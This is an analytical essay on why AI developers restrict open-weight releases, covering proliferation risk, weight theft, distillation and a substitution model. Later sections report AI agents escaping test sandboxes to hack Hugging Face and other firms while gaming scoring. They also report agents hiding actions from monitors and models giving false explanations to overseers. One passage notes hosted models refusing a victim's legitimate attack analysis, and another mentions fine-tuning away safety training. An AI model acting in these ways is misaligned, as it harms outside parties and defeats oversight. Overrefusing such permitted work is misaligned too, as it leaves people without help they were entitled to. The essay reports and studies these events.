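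But the prospect of more money later can't explain the laboratory result, because keeping control brought the subjects no later payoff. It also explains Cirne's behavior poorly. He had learned that a professional manager could build a more valuable company than he could, yet he arranged his next one so that nobody could replace him. Wasserman (2008) argues in *The founder's dilemma* that founders face a choice between being "rich" and being "king", because the two goals are largely incompatible. He finds that replacing the founder brings higher returns more often than not. A founder who cared only about money would step aside in those cases, but many do so only when a board forces them.

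Adding an offer of money to the earlier test of handing the decision to a trusted outside body would help distinguish founders' motives. A founder who wants money should accept a high enough payment, one who fears misuse should accept the trusted body, and one who simply wants to be in charge would refuse both. This test is more useful than arguing that a founder who gives up money now must expect even more later, because that argument fits every sacrifice and so can't be tested.

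Nobody in 2017 made Musk or Altman an offer of this kind that would settle the matter. They were arguing over a company whose shares would carry both votes and profits, so a demand for a majority of the shares fits all three descriptions. The sceptic's explanation can also be reversed, since a founder may pursue money in order to gain control. OpenAI's founders turned to a for-profit company because they needed billions of dollars to build AGI, and none of them could control an AGI without the money to build it.

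## The fear of spreading a dangerous capability

A developer that doesn't want to be in charge may still refuse to publish a model because it fears what strangers would do with it. This fear belongs under χJ, the harm to others that the developer counts as its own. It concerns a few abilities, mainly finding and exploiting software weaknesses and helping amateurs make biological weapons, rather than open models in general. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July 2026 Anthropic post that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

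### Why nobody can take a release back

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a model after publishing its weights can warn people, but it can't change the copies they already hold. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A licence restrains only people who respect it. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open models ended up in Chinese military use, which Meta's licence prohibited.

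Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away with very little work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a research team that undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than 20 cents, and a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough.

The 20-cent attack worked on a hosted OpenAI model, through a service that lets customers adapt it. The evidence shows that hosting protects the public only if the developer watches what customers do. But a host can inspect the training examples, close the service or cut off the customer, and nobody can do any of this with a copy on someone else's computer. Gomes therefore goes too far in concluding that restricting weights leaves the core of the problem untouched.

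Most people who download a model mean no harm, so the danger depends on whether a very small number of them could do great harm. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a forum post prompted by Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, estimates that publishing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 expected deaths a year. Nearly all of these come from a small chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people by the post's count. Raising the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths. The post assumes an increase of "somewhat more" than 0.1 points, but reaching 100,000 deaths requires about 0.3 points, or deadlier pandemics. Its author calls the figure very uncertain because it depends on how many moderately competent people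 want to start a pandemic, which nobody knows.

The author nevertheless thinks that publishing these models would probably do more good than harm. Open weights help outside researchers study AI safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do, and the author considers a later loss of control over AI a much greater danger than bioterrorism. The author also expects publication to do more harm than good once models can substantially speed up AI research or spread on their own. A developer can therefore accept that released weights can't be recalled, that users can remove safeguards and that a few users could kill many people, and still decide to publish. To withhold a model because of these risks, it must also believe that the harm would outweigh the benefits of release.

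### From a 2016 email to GPT-3

Within weeks of announcing OpenAI, its founders discussed making it less open. Ilya Sutskever proposed this in an email dated 2 January 2016 (UPI, 2024). He was worried about a "hard takeoff", an extremely fast increase in an AI's abilities. If that happened, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a huge amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind (Willison, 2024). Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI. He thought everyone should benefit from the results, but OpenAI didn't have to share the science. Elon Musk replied "Yup" (OpenAI, 2024).

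Sutskever worried about a well-equipped rival laboratory rather than an amateur with a laptop, and about scientific knowledge more than weights. His email is good evidence that the fear came before the business, because OpenAI had no product to protect in January 2016. In the same email, he said that sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. So OpenAI's early openness also served its own interests, and its leaders expected to abandon it later.

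OpenAI first acted on this fear with GPT-2. In February 2019 it announced the model, which could write passable paragraphs, but published only a small version. It said that people might use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or send spam. It then published larger versions one at a time, ending with the largest in November.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model broke with custom. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, Shevlane explains that the field expected people to upload their models with their papers so that others could check the results. Researchers treated a trained model as a scientific result, although strangers could also use it as a tool. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Shevlane recounts that an undergraduate reproduced GPT-2, and that in August 2019 two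 researchers from Brown University published their own full-sized version, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. The fear was probably exaggerated, since GPT-2 was a weak model and the copy from Brown caused no visible disaster either, though the delay might also have worked. The delay is still fairly good evidence that OpenAI was sincere, or at least that it wanted something other than sales, since it wasn't selling GPT-2 and gained no revenue by holding it back.

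GPT-3 followed in 2020, and OpenAI offered it only through an API. The company explained that selling access would pay for research, that most people couldn't afford to run such a large model, and that hosting it made it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI had delayed GPT-2's release out of caution, but restricting access to GPT-3 also brought in money, which has made the company's motives harder to separate since.

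OpenAI has since published weights again. Commey notes that before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, the company trained them adversarially to see how dangerous a determined user could make them. This is consistent with a fear of particular abilities rather than of openness itself, though OpenAI kept its best models on its own servers.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The restricted releases of 2026 resemble GPT-2 more than GPT-3, because developers turned away customers who wanted to pay. In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the general public, and it announced no plans for a commercial release. It did publish a 244-page model card (a technical description of a model and its risks). *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, in deeplearning.ai's newsletter, reported that Anthropic had never before published a model card for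 a model it wasn't offering commercially.

The model was unusually good at breaking into software. Anthropic said that Mythos had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. Such a discovery can help a defender repair a program or an attacker break into it. Anthropic therefore started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that could make repairs, including launch partners such as Amazon Web Services and over 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. It presented the restriction as a way for defenders to make repairs before then.

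In June it invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. On 9 June it opened a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. *Behold Mythos!*, also from deeplearning.ai, describes Fable 5 as the same model as the new Claude Mythos 5, but with limits on what users can do. When someone asks Fable 5 about a high-risk subject in biology or cybersecurity, an older and weaker model usually answers instead. An Anthropic manager told Fortune (2026) that the company released it at that point largely because it had become more confident in these safeguards. (A government order soon took both models offline for nearly three weeks.)

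The public therefore waited about two months for most of what the model could do. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much this cost the company, because it hasn't published a forecast of the sales it would have made. Participants in Glasswing could buy access at $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to cover their use. The credits cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because they are valued at list price. The forgone sales were probably larger. If a general launch in April would have added, hypothetically, $500 million a month, waiting two months cost $1 billion. The loss would be smaller if customers who wanted Mythos bought Anthropic's older models in the meantime, since those were still on sale.

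Investors didn't penalize Anthropic for restricting Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) puts the company's valuation in May at $965 billion, more than OpenAI's, while the public still couldn't use the model. The restriction may even have impressed investors, in which case it offset part of its own cost.

Some software developers believe Anthropic presented a business constraint as concern for safety, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Safety Claims for Mythos Preview Face Developer Pushback*. In their view, large models are expensive to run, and a slow launch keeps costs down.

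Scarce computing power could explain why Anthropic limited the number of users in April. It explains less well how Anthropic chose them, since a company that was only short of chips could have raised the price or sold places to the highest bidders. Nor does it explain well why Anthropic opened Fable 5 to everybody in June but not the unrestricted version of the same model, which needs about as much computing power. We would expect this if Anthropic feared particular uses. But Anthropic may have obtained more chips between April and June, so the shortage could still have contributed to the original decision.

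### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI instead restricted its model's advanced cybersecurity abilities. On 1 September 2026 it announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its internal rules. Two days later it began giving selected organisations a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and it planned to add paying ChatGPT users and API customers within days. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would have the full abilities, though OpenAI said it would widen access through its Daybreak programme.

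Withholding only the advanced cyber functions costs OpenAI much less than withholding a whole model. It can still sell Astra to programmers, companies and students, and loses only the business of people who want those functions. Some of them are security professionals who would pay well, but OpenAI has published no estimate of the lost revenue. A shortage of computing power does not explain the restriction well, because it gives a company no reason to refuse one subject in particular. Fear of blame explains it better. After OpenAI's own agents broke into another company in July, OpenAI had strong legal and commercial reasons not to sell a hacking tool to strangers, whether or not it cared about the victims.

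Google announced a broader restriction on 30 September. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an AFP report published by Digital Journal, says that Google would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public "for now" and give it only to a restricted group. A week later, Google had lost at most a week of sales, and it could still sell its earlier models. It also earns most of its money elsewhere, so it can afford to wait longer than a company that depends on selling AI. A shortage of chips or an unfinished product would lead to the same announcement, and Google's reasons will be easier to judge once it says what has to change before the public gets the model.

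### Whom does withholding delay?

Even if these companies mean what they say, their restraint protects people only if it delays attackers more than it delays the defenders who could use the same model. Commey built a mathematical model of this problem.

Somebody who can't get a restricted model will look for a substitute. They may steal the weights, copy the model through its outputs, buy access through an intermediary or wait for another company to publish something as good. Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant yearly rate λ (lambda), so that its chance of having one after t years is

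1 − e^(−λt)

If the developer publishes the weights immediately, the chance becomes 1. The difference is what publication adds to the group's expected capability after t years:

q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group.

In Commey's illustration, skilled adversaries, such as a foreign intelligence agency or a criminal organisation, obtain a substitute for the restricted model at a rate of 0.95 a year, an average wait of about 1.05 years. The rate for defenders is 0.70, an average wait of about 1.43 years. If the model is equally useful to both (q = 1), then after one year of restriction the adversaries have a 61% chance of already holding a substitute, and publication adds only 0.39 to what they would have had anyway. The defenders have a 50% chance, and publication adds 0.50. Over that year, the restriction has therefore held back the defenders more than the adversaries.

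A third group consists of casual misusers, who would do harm if it were easy but won't go to much trouble. Commey puts their rate close to zero, because they would neither steal a model nor build one. The formula gives these results at different times:

| Time since the decision | Added for skilled adversaries | Added for defenders | Added for casual misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.79 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
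| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 years | 0.06 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Publication increases casual misusers' capability the most at every date. These figures measure capability, not harm, so the comparison also needs a value for what each group does with that capability. Suppose, with invented values, that a full unit of capability lets defenders prevent 10 units of damage, skilled adversaries cause 6 and casual misusers cause 2. After one year, publication prevents about 5.0 units of damage and causes about 4.3 (2.3 from skilled adversaries and 2.0 from casual misusers). The net benefit is roughly 0.65 units if publication causes no further permanent harm. Withholding the model would be better if that further harm exceeded 0.65 units, or if a full unit of capability let casual misusers cause 3 units of damage instead of 2.

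The result is also sensitive to q. If the model is more than about 1.3 times as useful to skilled adversaries as to defenders, publishing it helps the adversaries more than the defenders after one year, even though the adversaries find substitutes faster.

Commey considers arrangements like Glasswing as well, in which chosen defenders get the model first. A head start is worth something only if the defenders finish their repairs before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ (mu) be the yearly rate at which defenders finish and τ (tau) the length of the head start in years. The chance of success is then

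μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

with λ as the adversaries' rate. Commey's illustrative value for μ is 2.5, an average of about five months. A head start of two months, roughly the gap between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, would then succeed 32% of the time, and a full year would succeed 70% of the time. This is a little unfair to Anthropic, because Fable 5 didn't give the public the dangerous functions and the real head start was therefore longer. But it shows why the speed of repairs matters more than the number of organisations on the list. With slow defenders and fast adversaries (μ = 0.5 and λ = 4), even a year succeeds only 11% of the time.

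All these rates are assumptions. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long each group needs to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how much harm casual misusers would do. The choice of assumptions largely determines which policy comes out best. With the illustrative values, a long head start for defenders does slightly better than publishing with safeguards, and both do clearly better than permanent restriction. When Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values, permanent restriction was best in 18% of them. That share fell to 8% with a narrower range of values and rose to 32% with a wider one. These percentages describe the combinations he tried and aren't probabilities. A developer can use the model to work out which facts would justify its restriction, but not to prove that the restriction is justified.

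Commey treats each group's search for a substitute as independent of the others', a simplification that matters especially for what happened in 2026. But when a company publishes a strong model, everybody gets a substitute on the same day, including casual misusers who weren't looking for one.

### When a substitute is months away

The most serious objection to withholding a model is that such substitutes now arrive quickly. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the research group Epoch AI that found open models 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. Commey reports that in cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute measured a gap of six to ten months during most of 2025, before it shrank to the four to seven months mentioned earlier. If that range holds for Mythos, which Anthropic announced in early April, a comparable model that anyone can download would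 appear between August and November.

Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the model's weights eleven days later. Shepard and Eastland, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, describe it as a rival to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Running it takes a lot of hardware, but other companies can do so and sell access. Xataka's *Dario Amodei, CEO de Anthropic* notes that Moonshot's licence requires a commercial agreement only from hosting businesses with more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months, so a smaller business can start hosting the model without one.

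In Commey's formula, an average wait of five and a half months gives a rate of about 2.2 a year. Publication would then add only 0.11 after one year for anybody who can use the open substitute, and the developer would have given up a year of revenue to delay them by less than six months. Commey warns against treating the gap between two release dates as the time a given attacker needs. A criminal may take months to get a new model working, or may have stolen a better one already. The Institute's figures also come partly from internal tests. The calculation still gives a fair idea of how little a lone developer can achieve by withholding a model for long periods.

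The objection gets stronger if restriction hurts defenders in the meantime. The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, argues that volunteers who maintain open-source software will find fewer flaws if they are left out of programmes like Glasswing, while people with the means and the motive will get hold of strong models anyway. Commey describes how restrictions hindered the model-sharing company Hugging Face after an AI agent broke into its systems in July 2026. Its staff asked hosted commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open model they ran on their own machines. The safeguards that developers had put on the hosted models to prevent misuse had also kept a victim from using them to investigate an attack. One incident doesn't show how often this happens.

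Gomes extends the argument to whole countries. He argues that governments and companies that can't get leading models will turn to foreign providers or unapproved tools, and that nobody will then supervise what they do. His evidence includes a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees were using prohibited AI tools. Employees evading an employer's rules are very different from terrorists finding a substitute for Mythos, so the survey only weakly supports the claim about dangerous uses.

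### What a few months can buy

Defenders of withholding reply that it was always meant to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them if it took no effort, not to stop a foreign intelligence service. These people may far outnumber skilled adversaries, and even safeguards that an expert can remove in minutes will discourage some of them.

This reply holds only until somebody else publishes a comparable model, because even casual misusers, who won't search for a substitute, can then download one as easily as anyone. Withholding a model therefore only delays their misuse. In cybersecurity, a delay of a few months may be enough to matter, because software companies can repair thousands of flaws in that time. If developers restrict each new model in this way, defenders will always have better tools than the public, even though each restriction is short.

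The same few months look much less useful in biology. Amodei points out that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case. A five-month head start would barely be enough time to begin that work. Anyone who takes this danger seriously has to hope that nobody publishes such a model for years, which no single developer can ensure.

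A developer that withholds a model needlessly loses some revenue and deprives some defenders of its use, but it can still publish the model later, whereas a developer that publishes a model and then discovers it can help start a pandemic can't undo the release. This is a good reason to wait and test when nobody can estimate the danger well. It doesn't justify waiting forever, because keeping the choice open becomes less valuable as tests give answers and other companies make the same abilities public.

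The argument therefore applies most strongly to the leading developer. The first company to publish a model with a dangerous ability gives that ability to everyone, while the fifth adds little. Motives are hard to infer, however, because commercial interest favors the same choices. Under Mladenovic and colleagues' rule, the leader has the most to lose by opening its model, and a laggard has something to gain. Anthropic and Moonshot could each have acted on principle in 2026, but each company's choice also suited its market position.

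### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot's model set off a public argument. American officials accused the company of copying American models, and the industry began to fear that Washington would ban Chinese open models. On 24 July a group of companies published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against such restrictions. It started with about 25 signatories. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) later counted 235, including Amazon and OpenAI.

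The signatories conceded that open weights carry real risks, that the developer loses control of the weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI attackers use, and that outsiders can find and fix problems in a model they can inspect. They added that closed models can also fail or be hacked, and that relying on a few of them would make a failure in any one catastrophic.

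Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that didn't sign, according to Axios. Shepard and Eastland report that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused it of lobbying to hold back Chinese competitors that threatened its business. On 27 July, Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever asked for a ban on open weights and said that keeping Chinese models from American businesses wouldn't help, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

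His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States, whether or not the weights were public. Misuse of open models was his second concern. He suggested that the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and hands to the Chinese military. His claim about open weights was narrower than his critics made it out to be. He agreed with the letter that they widen access and strengthen competition, but he doubted that they necessarily help defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He wanted developers to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release, and to base release decisions on the results.

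Amodei is right that the signatories took it for granted that defenders would gain more than attackers. As Commey's model shows, that depends on quantities nobody has measured, and the answer may differ between software and biology. Amodei's own proposal also has a problem, because testing a model alone can't reveal the balance between attackers and defenders. A developer can test whether the model helps with a dangerous task, but the balance also depends on how quickly people find substitutes and make repairs. Xataka adds that Amodei's conditions might make publishing a powerful model almost impossible, even without a ban.

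Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models, so it profits when anyone publishes one. Fortune (2026) reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told readers that the world needs both open and closed frontier models. Both kinds run on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI and Google could sign without publishing anything. Anthropic would benefit from the measures Amodei supported, since tighter controls on chips and on copying would slow its Chinese competitors. He rejected a ban that, by his own account, would have protected American AI companies from competition. That is some evidence of motives other than money, but he gave up little by rejecting an unpopular measure that the government hadn't adopted.

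Anthropic's older models make it easier to separate fear from profit as a motive. The Claude models of 2023 are far weaker than models that anyone can already download, so publishing them would give attackers almost nothing new. By Amodei's standard they would be a public good, yet Anthropic has not released their weights. It may want to protect its technical methods, or may not think a release is worth the work. Fear of proliferation can't explain why it keeps those models closed, though it may well explain why it held back Mythos.

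## Fear of theft, copying and a model that oversteps its limits

A developer can lose control of a model without choosing to let it spread. Someone may steal the weights or train a copy on the model's answers, or the model may act outside its instructions.

### Five levels of protection against theft

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, defines five numbered levels of security. A company reaches a given level if its defences would probably stop a particular kind of attacker.

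| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 experienced people, a year, $10 million |
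| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experienced people, several years, $1 billion |

The lower levels need little more than the good practice of any careful company. At the third, the developer keeps the weights on a few guarded systems and gives far fewer employees access. The top levels require isolated networks and specialised hardware, and RAND did not think in 2024 that any company could reach the fifth without years of work and help from national-security agencies. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate the technological readiness of weight security as "medium", meaning it still takes significant effort to implement. They give the lowest rating to a more radical idea, making models run only on particular hardware so that most thieves could not use them.

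These protections cost money, but the loss of speed may hurt a developer more. Researchers run fewer experiments if they need a colleague's approval to open a model, or if they must work on an isolated machine without their usual software. If the rules slowed research by 10%, the company would lose about five weeks of progress in a year, which is a lot if it leads its rivals by only a few months.

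A cheaper measure is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, as Anthropic began to do in May 2025. This slows a thief because the weights file is very large. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. Copying them would take about 39 hours at 10 megabytes a second and more than five months at 100 kilobytes a second. The limit still has to let normal traffic through, and a patient thief can try to hide the copying among that traffic.

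### What the developers say they have done

Anthropic described its latest protections in November 2026. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also replacing outside suppliers' software with its own. The repairs are reassuring, but they also show how many issues existed at a company already guarding some of the world's most valuable files. Anthropic says the number is typical of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry.

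OpenAI's 2026 announcements deal mostly with containing its models. Fortune (2026) lists more monitoring, more isolated test environments and fewer weaknesses that a model could exploit. Many of these barriers also protect against theft, because a network that stops a model from sending data out also makes it harder for a thief to do so. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends RAND security levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, but this isn't a claim to have reached those levels. Outsiders can check little of what any of these companies say about their security.

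People can gain unauthorised use of a model without stealing its weights. *Particularly dangerous* (Kutuzov, 2026) mentions a Bloomberg report that unauthorised users got access to Mythos Preview while Anthropic was restricting it. The developer can cut off such users once it notices them, which it couldn't do to someone who had stolen the weights.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation doesn't require a break-in. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary heavy user could reach. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to Congress the same month.

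Both accusations remain unverified. Anthropic identified the laboratories mainly from its own account data, and it had a commercial interest in the conclusion. American officials' charge against Moonshot in July would count as independent confirmation only if they showed separate evidence. Even if every exchange took place as Anthropic described, the count wouldn't show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from Claude.

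Developers respond by watching for suspicious accounts, closing them and limiting what customers can see. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning and showed users a summary. The company said it had considered competitive advantage, the user's experience and the possibility of monitoring the hidden text for signs of trouble, so its stated reasons included both commercial and safety concerns.

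### How much security would profit alone buy?

The theft of a powerful model would destroy much of the company's value and spread a dangerous ability, so even a purely commercial developer would spend a great deal to prevent it. Security spending therefore suggests a motive other than money only if it exceeds what such a developer would spend.

A simple calculation helps here. Suppose a company spends s a year on security, that p(s) is the chance of theft in that year, and that theft would cost the company L and other people H. As before, χ is the share of harm to others that the company counts as its own. It chooses s to make this total as small as possible:

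s + p(s) × (L + χH)

If the chance of theft starts at p₀ and falls exponentially with spending, so that p(s) = p₀e^(−s/k), where k sets how much money it takes to reduce the risk, the best amount to spend is

s = k × ln(p₀(L + χH) / k)

In an invented example, the chance of theft is 10% with no spending, and each additional $100 million removes 63% of the remaining risk (k = $100 million). Theft would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $40 billion. A company that cares only about profit spends $230 million and accepts a 1% chance of theft. A company that also counts half the harm to others spends $340 million and reduces the chance to 0.33%. Its concern for others cuts the risk by two thirds, but an outsider couldn't detect that concern from the budget, because a company that cared only about profit and expected to lose $30 billion from theft would spend the same amount.

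The size of the commercial loss depends on what the thief does with the weights. A criminal who publishes them ruins the developer's business, but the developer may not lose a single customer if a foreign intelligence agency quietly uses them for its own cyberattacks, although that could do more harm. Some people who worry about AI have argued that leaks might be useful because they would reduce the profits that fund the race to build more powerful models. But the attackers most able to steal a frontier model have the least reason to publish it, so a theft could easily spread the danger without reducing those profits.

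A company that spent more on security than was commercially optimal would therefore defend against quiet thieves, at levels 4 and 5, even when this slowed its own research. It would also guard a model that no longer sells but could still help an attacker. Anthropic's restricted clusters may partly do this. But Mathur reports that Anthropic also wants to use such environments to protect its algorithmic secrets, the methods that make training more efficient, and a competitor could profit from those immediately.

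### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

The fear of a model that oversteps its limits became much more concrete on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI announced that its own AI agents had broken into the model-sharing company Hugging Face. (The last section described Hugging Face's investigation of the attack.) An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, without a person approving each step. OpenAI had been testing the agents' cybersecurity skills in an environment that was supposed to be closed, but they got out and attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test.

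METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. It thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The model was working on a task from OpenAI's staff, rather than for a thief or a customer misusing it, but it pursued the task in a way the staff hadn't authorised.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents at other developers. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and said on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a case on 5 August. Google admitted on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

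### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI first slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it was worried about the model's own hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it, too, had paused training. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its test environments and extended its monitoring. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It later explained that it restarted the run that day under new safety and security requirements. After the restart, it still held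 back some smaller experimental runs.

Despite a longer list of precautions, there was another escape in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped using them internally until 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

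During those 11 days, OpenAI set teams of agents to find ways out of its environments. They found several, including some that relied on previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI fixed them before training resumed. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found a weakness earlier in 2026 that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes.

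On 28 September, while training was still stopped, OpenAI said it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The model was better at persisting with a task, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Both may come from the same ability, since a model that keeps working past obstacles may also work past prohibitions.

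Reports differ on whether OpenAI delayed the model or abandoned it. Either way, the company gave up an upgrade but still had other models to sell. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for less than a month. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that OpenAI had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before and promised more models soon.

### Anthropic's change of position

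On August 14 Anthropic said it wouldn't have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In February it had dropped a promise to pause under certain conditions. But at the end of August it disclosed that it had suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

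In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. His main reasons were AI's growing ability to improve itself and the Hugging Face attack, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

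On 30 November he announced that Anthropic itself would delay the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no specific incident had caused the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if its safety work wasn't good enough by January. The company was moving more than 100 additional employees to that work.

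Several news reports confused this delay with a different one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a release, but the model hadn't begun pretraining and was nowhere near release. Anthropic had separately stopped the general release of some finished models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, and it gave no end date for that. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it tested that model further. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic had continued to release updates to its Mythos and Fable models in recent months.

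Six weeks is a long time for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months ahead or behind, as Amodei pointed out. But the delay looks smaller given Anthropic's own pace. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR had just estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would achieve as much as 92 weeks at the old speed. Progress didn't stop, since smaller-scale research was continuing, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

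### Why keeping a model inside doesn't make it safe

Withholding a model from customers keeps them from misusing it, but doesn't limit what the model may do while the developer's own staff train, test and use it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

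Internal use can be more dangerous than release. Employees may give an agent access to the company's code and computers, which no customer would get. They may also ask it to help build its successor, so a fault in the first model could affect the second. The developer may also apply a lower standard to models used internally. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe in both settings, but added that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". Someone could also still steal a withheld model from the server where it is stored.

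Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic employees were using an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding, agent tasks and producing data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to sell them. If so, the lack of a release is not evidence of fear. A company that wanted to keep a research advantage to itself would also use a model this way.

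Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI took up the problem in November. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises an Axios report in which more than two dozen sources described disagreements over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to continue training new ones at all. The employees worried that rewarding a model for passing tests can teach it to cheat, and that the most advanced models increasingly concealed their reasoning or gave false explanations that would satisfy the people monitoring them.

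The sources were anonymous and outsiders can't examine the models, so it is hard to know how common this behaviour was. But if it occurs at all, it weakens the case for internal use, because a developer that relies on reading a model's reasoning may not notice when the model oversteps its limits. *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (The News International, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

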